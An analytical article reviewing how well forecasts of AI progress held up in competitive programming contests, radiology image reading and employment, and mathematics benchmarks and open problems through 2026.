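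The choice of comparison group changes the percentile most for weak models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without reasoning at length first, had a rating of 808. OpenAI put it at the 11th percentile of active contestants, but the same rating is at the 31st percentile of all participants.

Near the top, small differences in percentile correspond to large differences in rating, as in chess. An earlier OpenAI system with a rating of 2214 was at the 98th percentile, less than two percentile points below o3. But o3's rating is 510 points higher, so it should finish ahead of the earlier system in about 95% of rounds.

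### LiveCodeBench Pro and its forecasts

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, June 2025) tested the claim that models had overtaken elite programmers. The team, which included olympiad medalists, collected 584 problems from Codeforces and from the leading contests for school and university students. They captured the problems as the contests took place, which made it less likely that models had seen the answers. They called problems rated up to 2000 easy, those up to 3000 medium and the rest hard. The best model, o4-mini with high reasoning effort, solved 83% of the easy problems, 53% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

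LiveCodeBench Pro gives o4-mini an overall rating of 2116, although OpenAI had reported 2719. The main difference was that OpenAI allowed several attempts and let the model run its code, while LiveCodeBench Pro allowed one attempt and no tools. With ten attempts, the rating of a version of o4-mini with medium reasoning effort rose from 1793 to 2334. The paper suggests that access to tools explains most of the remaining gap of about 400 points.

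The models' ratings also varied much more from topic to topic than people's did. o4-mini performed above 2400, the threshold for the Codeforces grandmaster title, in combinatorics and two other topics where standard techniques help a lot. Its rating was about 1500 on interactive problems, in which a program must exchange messages with the judge. Most models were below 1500 in areas such as game theory, where a solution depends on spotting a new idea.

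The team also compared 125 failed submissions by the smaller model o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic and 25 fewer in writing the code. Its programs also failed the example printed with the problem 45 more times than the people's programs did. Contestants normally check that example before submitting, but o3-mini could not run its code during the test, which caused some of its failures.

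In a survey that ended on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, five years ahead of that forecast. Todd (2026) had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, more than most, and says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best model reached 53% by the end of 2025.

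These scores rest on very few problems: the hard set had 15 at the time, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post. A score of 33% means the model solved five, and the median expert's 14% means about two. Several models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. The early success was real, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence about how fast the models were improving.

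Part of the forecasters' error came from the shape of the curve. Todd says he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The Elo formula shows something similar. Take a problem rated 3100 and a model that gains 300 points at a time:

| Model's rating | Chance of solving a problem rated 3100 |
|---|---|
| 2400 | 2% |
| 2700 | 9% |
| 3000 | 36% |
| 3300 | 76% |

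A model that scores close to zero on hard problems may be only a few hundred rating points from solving a third of them, even when more than 99.9% of human contestants cannot solve them. OpenAI's models gained almost 2,000 points between GPT-4o and o3, which was much larger than any of the distortions in *When Elo Lies*. A forecaster who followed the trend in ratings would therefore have done better than one who relied on the scores for hard problems.

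### Results in live contests

Live contests avoid most of the problems with simulated ratings. The questions are new, the model is timed, and the organizers count failed attempts in the order they arrive. Models have been tested this way at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, and contests on the Japanese site AtCoder.

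| Contest | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI | 213 of 600 points, 49th percentile |
| AtCoder finals 2025, heuristic | OpenAI | 2nd, behind one person |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | 6th, behind five of 330 people |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | All 12 problems, ahead of every team |
| AtCoder finals 2026, heuristic | OpenAI | 1st |
| AtCoder finals 2026, algorithm | OpenAI | 1st, with 8,300 points to 4,300 |
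| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA | 535.4 points, against 498.27 for the best person |

A heuristic contest sets one open-ended task, and contestants keep improving their solutions until time runs out. Heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat OpenAI's model after ten hours in AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final. Sakana AI later won a regular four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people.

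In June 2025, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* compared models with the medal thresholds of past contests and expected gold medals in the near future. But *LiveCodeBench Pro*, published the same month, still found a significant gap between models and the best people. In August, OpenAI's system reached gold-medal level at the IOI under the contestants' time limit and cap of 50 submissions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025). In September, Google's Gemini also reached gold-medal level at the ICPC and solved a problem that no university team solved, according to Breuer's *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2025). *LiveCodeBench Pro* had correctly measured what one model could do in a single attempt, but this was a poor guide to what a company could achieve with several models and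 many attempts.

In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a model might be the best competitive programmer in the world by the end of that year. OpenAI's system beat every team at the ICPC, but it didn't finish ahead of the best individuals at the IOI or AtCoder in 2025. It did so at the 2026 AtCoder finals, with the maximum score of 8,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that two of the five problems held it up for hours. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said that the company could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier, which suggests that Altman's date was slightly too early.

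The performance of a different company's system, NVIDIA's, confirmed the result at the next IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the system worked under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) gives the same top human score, 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China.

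Even in a live contest, a system's rank depends on how much computation its developers use on each problem. At the IOI in 2024, OpenAI's system generated thousands of candidate programs and could submit 50 per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362 points instead of 213, just enough for gold. Ginsburg's team tested a smaller NVIDIA model on the 2025 IOI problems. It scored 291 points on its own, well below the gold threshold, and 468, above the threshold, when a program repeatedly tested and revised its answers.

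A rank also gives little information about how far ahead a first-place system is. The organizers of the 2026 heuristic final chose a task meant to suit people, but OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak, the previous year's winner, guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match its score, though he stressed that the number was hard to predict, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

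## Radiology: matching experts on images and the forecast of replacement

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images for a living, so a program that matched them seemed to threaten the whole occupation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In The New Republic (2024), a radiology resident who quotes the forecast reports knowing at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

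The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read images better than people from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise. The advice also assumed that hospitals would then need far fewer radiologists, which depends on law, insurance, demand for scans and the other work radiologists do. When the ten years ended in late 2026, AI was ahead of most radiologists in tests on some kinds of image, and the United States had more radiologists than in 2016.

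### How CheXNet reached "radiologist level"

The best-known early result came a year after the forecast, when Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a neural network on about 99,000 chest X-rays to estimate the probability that an image shows pneumonia. Four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labeled 420 other X-rays from the same collection, and the team compared the radiologists' labels with the network's.

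The team measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really show the disease) with recall (the share of diseased images that the reader flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

No laboratory test settled which patients had pneumonia, so the researchers compared each reader's labels with those of the other four readers, treating each of the four in turn as the truth, and averaged the results. Suppose one radiologist marks 50 of the 420 images as pneumonia, and another reader marks 60, including 24 of the same ones. Judged against the first, the second reader has a precision of 40%, a recall of 48% and an F1 score of about 0.44.

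CheXNet scored 0.435, about the same as the reader in this example. The four radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, an average of 0.387, so CheXNet came second of the five. The 95% confidence interval for its lead over the average radiologist ran from 0.005 to 0.084. Because the score measures agreement, a program may have an advantage that has little to do with accuracy. A network trained on labels from thousands of radiology reports may learn something close to the average opinion, which would match individual radiologists more often than they match one another.

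Later accounts made the claim stronger. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet as more accurate than "a panel of board-certified radiologists", although one of the four radiologists scored higher than the program.

### What the comparison left out

The radiologists in the CheXNet test had less information than they would have in a hospital. They saw one frontal image, without the patient's history or earlier scans. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view, and that a radiologist can use a history of fever and cough to recognize a vague shadow as pneumonia. The program also lacked this information, but it had never learned to use it.

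The test also covered only one condition. The team extended CheXNet to 14, but a radiologist reading a chest X-ray has to notice anything that might matter. Mousa explains that most commercial models detect one finding in one type of image, so covering even a modest part of a day's work would mean switching among dozens of them. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans that American hospitals perform.

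Hospitals use different machines and record their data differently. Mousa reports that a model's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from hospitals where it was not trained. Of the 2024 models whose developers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. Models can also misread unusual images. One radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they create.

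### Broader models and new hospitals

These objections were strong in 2017 but have weakened. In September 2026, Alibaba's Damo Academy and a Zhejiang University hospital published RADAR, a model that looks for 146 findings in 18 parts of the abdomen. According to its developers' summary, *RADAR*, the model learned from the written reports on more than 400,000 CT examinations, so doctors did not have to mark each abnormality by hand. It matches each organ in the scan with the part of the report that describes it.

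新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) gives RADAR's results as AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with a condition higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. RADAR averaged 0.913 in its developers' internal test of 39,160 examinations, about 0.895 at eight outside medical centers, and 0.904 on 17 urgent conditions in 27,267 emergency scans. AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would* reports that Merlin, another CT model, also performed consistently on more than 44,000 outside scans. RADAR's drop of about 0.02 at outside centers is far smaller than the drops Mousa describes, though her figures are for accuracy in general, not specifically AUC.

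RADAR's developers also tested it against 26 radiologists from 14 institutions on scans of 300 patients. The Paper's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) reports that it did better than 23 of them, which puts it at the 88th percentile. But 15 of the 26 were junior doctors, and RADAR outperformed all of them. Among the 11 senior doctors, it outperformed 8, or 73%. That is still a strong result, and more persuasive than CheXNet's because it covers so many conditions.

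An AUC does not show how many false alarms a doctor would face. If a program checked for 146 findings and wrongly flagged each one in 2% of the patients who lacked it, a healthy patient's scan would produce about three false alarms on average. RADAR's developers present it as an aid to radiologists. When the 26 doctors read scans with its prompts, they detected about 10% more disease and took 30.7% less time per case.

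### Breast screening

Breast screening offers the best evidence on whether good test results carry over to patients, and the early evidence was discouraging. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, after trials in which radiologists did better with such software than without it. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which adopted the software. Doctors at those seven performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

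More recent programs do much better in tests. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on mammograms from earlier studies. In studies where radiologists read a prepared set of images, AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for the radiologists. In studies that compared AI with radiologists' decisions in actual screening programs, the two performed about equally. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammogram readers whose accuracy on a test set had essentially no correlation with their accuracy on live patients. An expert baseline from a prepared test can therefore understate how well the same experts perform at work.

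The Swedish MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), avoided this problem by measuring what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram.

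The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening has missed them or before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but did not establish a decrease. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

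This is better evidence than any comparison of test scores, because it includes the radiologists' reactions to the software. It supports using fewer radiologist hours per woman screened, but not eliminating radiologists, since at least one still read each mammogram.

### Chatbots on difficult cases

Patients and doctors also show scans to general-purpose chatbots, which have a different record from specialized systems. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested five of them on 50 difficult cases in September 2025. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30%. By November, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 57%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. A forecaster who concluded in September that chatbots were years behind trainees would have been wrong within three months.

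The second version, from 2026, has 200 cases and also tests whether a model expresses uncertainty when it may be wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is always confident but right on half the cases would therefore score zero, while one that gave the same correct answers and said "I don't know" to the rest would get half the available points.

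On a test that penalized misplaced confidence, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the panel. AI was therefore close to radiologists on these cases only if misplaced confidence was ignored, and such confidence matters a great deal to a patient with no doctor checking the answer.

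General-purpose models did worse on other tests from 2026. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that none passed a single mock paper based on the British exam for radiologists, though the company behind the report has an interest in that result because it sells a specialized alternative. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases, each with a feature known to mislead pattern-matching. The models tended to stop at the first abnormality, and they relied on a misleading patient history even when the image contradicted it. CheXNet's test left out patient histories, so it could not have revealed the second error. Because the researchers picked the cases for their difficulty, *ClinEdge* is better evidence about how models fail than about how often.

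Hinton's claim about performance was wrong at the five-year mark but partly right at ten years. By late 2026, specialized systems matched or beat most radiologists on mammograms and abdominal CT scans under test conditions, but no single system had done so across everything radiologists read.

### Employment, pay and cleared devices

The forecast that AI would replace radiologists failed much more clearly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports more radiologists, higher pay and thousands of vacancies. The CNN report *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) adds official projections and a count of FDA-cleared AI devices.

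| US measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Job postings, May 2026 | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open over 60 days | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Training posts offered, 2025 | 1,208, a record | Mousa |
| Projected job growth, 2024–2034 | 5%, against 3% for all occupations | *This job has become the ultimate case study* |
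| AI devices cleared for radiology | 1,041 of 1,357 | *This job has become the ultimate case study* |

The number of cleared devices is a poor guide to what AI can do. Mousa explains that a tool that assists a doctor only has to match a product already on the market, so clearance doesn't mean it performs like a radiologist. The number of devices is also a poor guide to how widely radiologists use AI. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists used any AI in their practice.

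Some reported shortages are of workers other than radiologists. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than a labor market of its size would normally have. Technologists operate the scanners and radiologists interpret the images, so a lack of technologists reveals little about whether AI can do a radiologist's work.

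### Why the jobs remained

One explanation is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and reviewing requests for imaging. If AI had taken over all the reading and nothing else had changed, these hospitals would still have needed 64% of their radiologists' hours.

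Partial automation saves far less time. If AI cuts reading time by 30.7%, as in the RADAR test, a radiologist who reads for 36% of the day saves about 11% of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If their other duties grew at the same rate, the work would still take 11% more hours than before (0.89 × 1.25 = 1.11). This result depends heavily on the 36% figure, which is old and comes from hospital staff. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and mostly read images, so AI could save them much more time.

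A second reason is that laws and insurance favor keeping a doctor involved. The FDA sets a much higher standard for software that works alone, which must detect and reject images it cannot read reliably. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Mousa reports that malpractice insurers often don't cover diagnoses made by software alone, partly because one faulty program could harm many patients. IDx-DR does screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, but only in adults with no earlier diagnosis and with photographs of sufficient quality. Its maker accepts liability if clinics follow those conditions.

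Faster reading can also increase demand for scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, as results came back faster and doctors ordered more scans.

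The narrowness of the tools probably explains most of what happened before 2025. Few hospitals had a system that could take over a radiologist's reading, so the legal barriers to doing without a radiologist were seldom the deciding factor. AI also could not have made reading much cheaper across the country, because half of radiologists did not use it. An aging population and wider health insurance are more likely causes of the rise in scans, although the switch from film suggests that cheaper reading could add to it later. Legal barriers will matter more as models like RADAR cover more of the work.

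There are reasons besides rules to keep a radiologist. Knowable Magazine quotes the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz, who imagines an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules while radiologists find 90%. The radiologist would still catch some of the nodules the AI missed, and if that were half of them, the pair would find 97.5%. But working with a machine can also make people less accurate. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists using computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of those using prompts seemed to take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was clear.

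### Whether the forecast was early or wrong

In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he considered himself wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, and says that AI makes radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", as quoted in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. This forecast is defensible for image reading, but it would not justify ending the training of radiologists.

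Others argue that replacement is still coming, but later than forecast. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI immediately, and other health executives point to breast screening and to savings. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* argues that AI cannot yet replace radiologists on any meaningful scale. Katz's argument is strongest for breast screening, where the MASAI trial supports a large cut in reading hours, and much weaker for a hospital's other scans, which no comparable trial covers.

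If a forecast is defended as early rather than wrong, it needs a new date, or nothing could show it to be wrong. The resident in The New Republic objects that such predictions can always be updated, however often they fail. Hinton gave a new date in 2023, when he said that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. Three years later, RADAR matched most of the radiologists in its test on abdominal CT. A forecaster who had concluded from the employment figures that AI was progressing slowly would have made the opposite mistake, underestimating its progress on images.

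The premature forecast was risky because radiologists take so long to train. After medical school, an American radiologist spends a preliminary year in general medicine, four years in radiology and one or two more in a subspecialty. If hospitals had stopped taking radiology residents in 2016, the country would by now be missing about five years' worth of new radiologists during a shortage, and training replacements would take at least as long.

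Gans thinks radiology's survival should make us more confident that AI will not displace people elsewhere, since this job seemed so exposed. That inference is sound only for occupations with similar protection. Software developers, for example, need no license, and no public insurer requires a developer to sign off on each program.

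## Mathematics contests and open problems: forecasts that were too slow

Nearly all forecasts about mathematics were too slow, unlike Hinton's forecast for radiology, which was too fast. In December 2024, the median respondent to a large survey of AI researchers expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. OpenAI's agents solved one of them in September 2026, and in November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

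Forecasters had in effect ranked mathematical tasks by how hard people find them, from school problems through olympiad medals and research-level calculations to famous open problems. AI progressed through them in roughly that order, but estimating the time between steps from how much harder people find each one produced errors of up to 28 years.

### The ladder and its expected dates

Most forecasts ranked MATH, a benchmark of problems from American high-school contests, lowest. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main world contest for school students, came next, followed by FrontierMath, a benchmark written by professional mathematicians. FrontierMath problems can take specialists hours or days, but each has a known answer. Theorems that nobody had proved ranked highest.

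Human results support this order. A few dozen students win an IMO gold medal each year, while people had solved only one Millennium problem, the Poincaré conjecture, before 2026. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that Grigori Perelman solved it and declined the prize.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a survey from the fall of 2023 that asked 2,778 researchers when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. About 250 people answered for each task. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% probability at 22 years for proving theorems that top journals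 would publish and at 27 years for solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium problem. Those were the two latest dates of the 39. Installing the electrical wiring in a new home came earlier, at 17 years.

The same survey asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast was 2047, three years before the date for solving a famous open problem. Respondents seem to have thought these problems were harder than any paid work.

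### Olympiad forecasts and medals

IMO contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems worth seven points apiece. About one contestant in twelve wins gold, and every contestant has already earned one of the six places on a national team.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months debating and revising their forecasts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. The expert figure may come from few people, since only five to nine AI specialists answered some of the tournament's other AI questions.

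An event correctly given a 2.3% chance still happens about once in 43 times. But the superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the results on MATH (9.3%) and on two language benchmarks (7.2% and 20.1%). If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 3 in 100,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 2 in 1,000 on the experts' figures. One fast trend raised all four scores, so the misses count as fewer than four separate errors, but bad luck is still a poor explanation for such a large shortfall.

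The first medal-level result came in July 2024, when two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points, which was enough for silver and one point short of gold. The conditions were far from those of the contest, since people first translated the problems into a formal language and the systems took up to three days on some of them, though they solved one within minutes.

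A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, working from the problems' ordinary wording. It scored 35 of 42 points, the cutoff for gold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several systems reached gold-medal level.

As with Leela's handicap games, the time limit affects how impressive a result looks. Three days is 16 times as long as a contest session. The 2024 silver score was good evidence that the problems were within reach of machines, though a skeptic could fairly say that it did not measure what the IMO measures in students. A system met the time limit a year later. It used a different method, so faster hardware explains only part of the change.

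Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on the same milestone against Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the forecast as a hit for Yudkowsky, but both thought a gold medal by 2025 was unlikely. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano gave it 8%.

### FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Its problems are unpublished and have answers that a program can check, which makes guessing and recall less useful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes leading mathematicians who described the problems as "our best guesses for challenges that would stump AI". The best score had been 2%, and OpenAI's o3 reached 25% within months.

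In August 2025 Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of his fellow panelists. The best model had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

A forecaster could have come closer by extrapolating the odds of a correct answer, which avoids the problem that a percentage has to flatten out near 100. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 2% is about 0.02, 25% is 0.33 and 40% is 0.67. If the odds grow by a constant factor each month, two lines through the early scores give quite different results for September 2026:

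- From o3's 25% in December 2024 to 40% a year later, the odds doubled. Nine more months at that pace give odds of 1.12, or a score of 53%.
- From the earlier 2% in November 2024, the odds grew 33-fold in 13 months. Nine more months at that pace give odds of about 7.5, or 88%.

The actual score, 94%, corresponds to odds of almost 16. Both lines give lower odds, but the one that includes the jump to o3 comes much closer. In early 2025 it was unclear whether that jump was the start of a new trend or a one-time gain. The calculation is rough because the scores come from different test set-ups.

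### Forecasts for famous problems

The 2054 figure comes from the next researcher survey in the same series, described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The organizers send most questions to a random fraction of respondents. If they divided the tasks as they had in 2023, about 140 researchers answered this question.

The estimate moved from about 2050 in the fall of 2023 to about 2054 in December 2024, although DeepMind's systems came within a point of olympiad gold in between. The four-year difference may mean little, because the first figure is an average of fitted curves and the second is a median. Still, there is no sign that the olympiad result led researchers to expect an earlier date.

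The wording of the question also affects the forecasts. In 2023 half the respondents estimated how likely a milestone was by given years, and the other half estimated when it would reach given probabilities. For machines that outperform workers at every task, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. The published dates combine the two. If the second wording shortened the 30-year estimate for open problems in the same proportion, the date would be about 2046, still 20 years late. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, advises readers of AI Impacts' *FAQ* to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

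A later panel, LEAP (2025), was closer. It collected forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between August 18 and September 15, 2025. Its question also counted cases in which AI only gave substantial help. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. If the yearly chance were constant over 15 years, it would be about 6%, and the event happened within one year. The early arrival is consistent with a 60% forecast for 2040, but it counts against the slow pace that the forecast implied.

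Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who foresaw such progress, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

| Forecast made | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance of the IMO gold result | July 2025 |
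| 2022 | Domain experts | 8.6% chance of the IMO gold result | July 2025 |
| Fall 2023 | AI researchers | Famous open problem by about 2050 | September 2026 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Famous open problem by about 2054 | September 2026 |
| August 2025 | Todd | FrontierMath at 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| August–September 2025 | Experts on the LEAP panel | 60% chance of a Millennium problem by 2040, with AI at least helping | September 2026 |

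### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For more than 90 years, mathematicians had asked whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed at some point in finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that a fluid starting at rest can blow up under a smooth outside force. The official statement of the prize problem accepts a blow-up of this kind.

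新智元's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026) describes the run. On September 1, OpenAI heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It used a model that had begun training four days earlier to run groups of agents on all the unsolved ones. The agents could message one another, run code and consult a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and solved a version with no outside force. OpenAI then moved the agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, using the Euler solution as a starting point. One group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

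Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to check the whole proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of an argument. Daily Baltic reports that the mathematicians who coordinated the run did not contribute as experts on the subject.

On October 6 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of other open problems, including a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Tim Santens, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought that problem was "complete science fiction".

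A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed on November 20. The hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof also covers a generalization of the hypothesis to a family of related functions.

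Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified every step the next day with several proof-checkers. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid blows up without any outside force.

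### Why human difficulty was a poor guide to dates

A problem can be hard for people because it needs a rare idea or because few people have time to work on it. If all 10,000 agents had worked the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The actual total was lower because some agents joined late. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments), roughly the text of a million books. No group of mathematicians has worked on one problem at that scale within a week.

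OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that the run cost about $10 million. The human ranking of problems doesn't indicate whether a company will spend that much on a single proof, so a forecast based on the ranking omits one factor that determined the date.

Memory limits people too, and a mathematician usually masters only a few areas and a handful of techniques. Roman Sauer, another contributor to the reactions on Proofs and Prompts, has a technique that replaces a geometric shape with a more flexible object from a different field. Sauer found it, and two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A model trained on most of the published literature can try such a technique on problems that its inventors never consider. This is one person's account, but few people know the technique better.

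A large group can be likely to solve a problem that would defeat almost any individual, but only if someone can recognize the attempt that worked. Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding. A mathematician who makes ten serious attempts in a career has about a 1% chance of finding the proof, while 10,000 independent attempts would find it more than 99.9% of the time. Real agents share one model and its weaknesses, so the gain is smaller, and if the model lacks a necessary idea, no number of copies will help.

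On Codeforces, OpenAI's o3 could only guess which of its many candidate programs was right, but in mathematics, Lean can check whether a proof is correct. In the Navier–Stokes run, this check came at the end and took less than a day, whereas human referees can need months or years for a difficult proof. The check was indispensable for the Riemann hypothesis, because reading the proof's 17 million lines at one line per second would take about 4,700 hours, more than two years of full-time work. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

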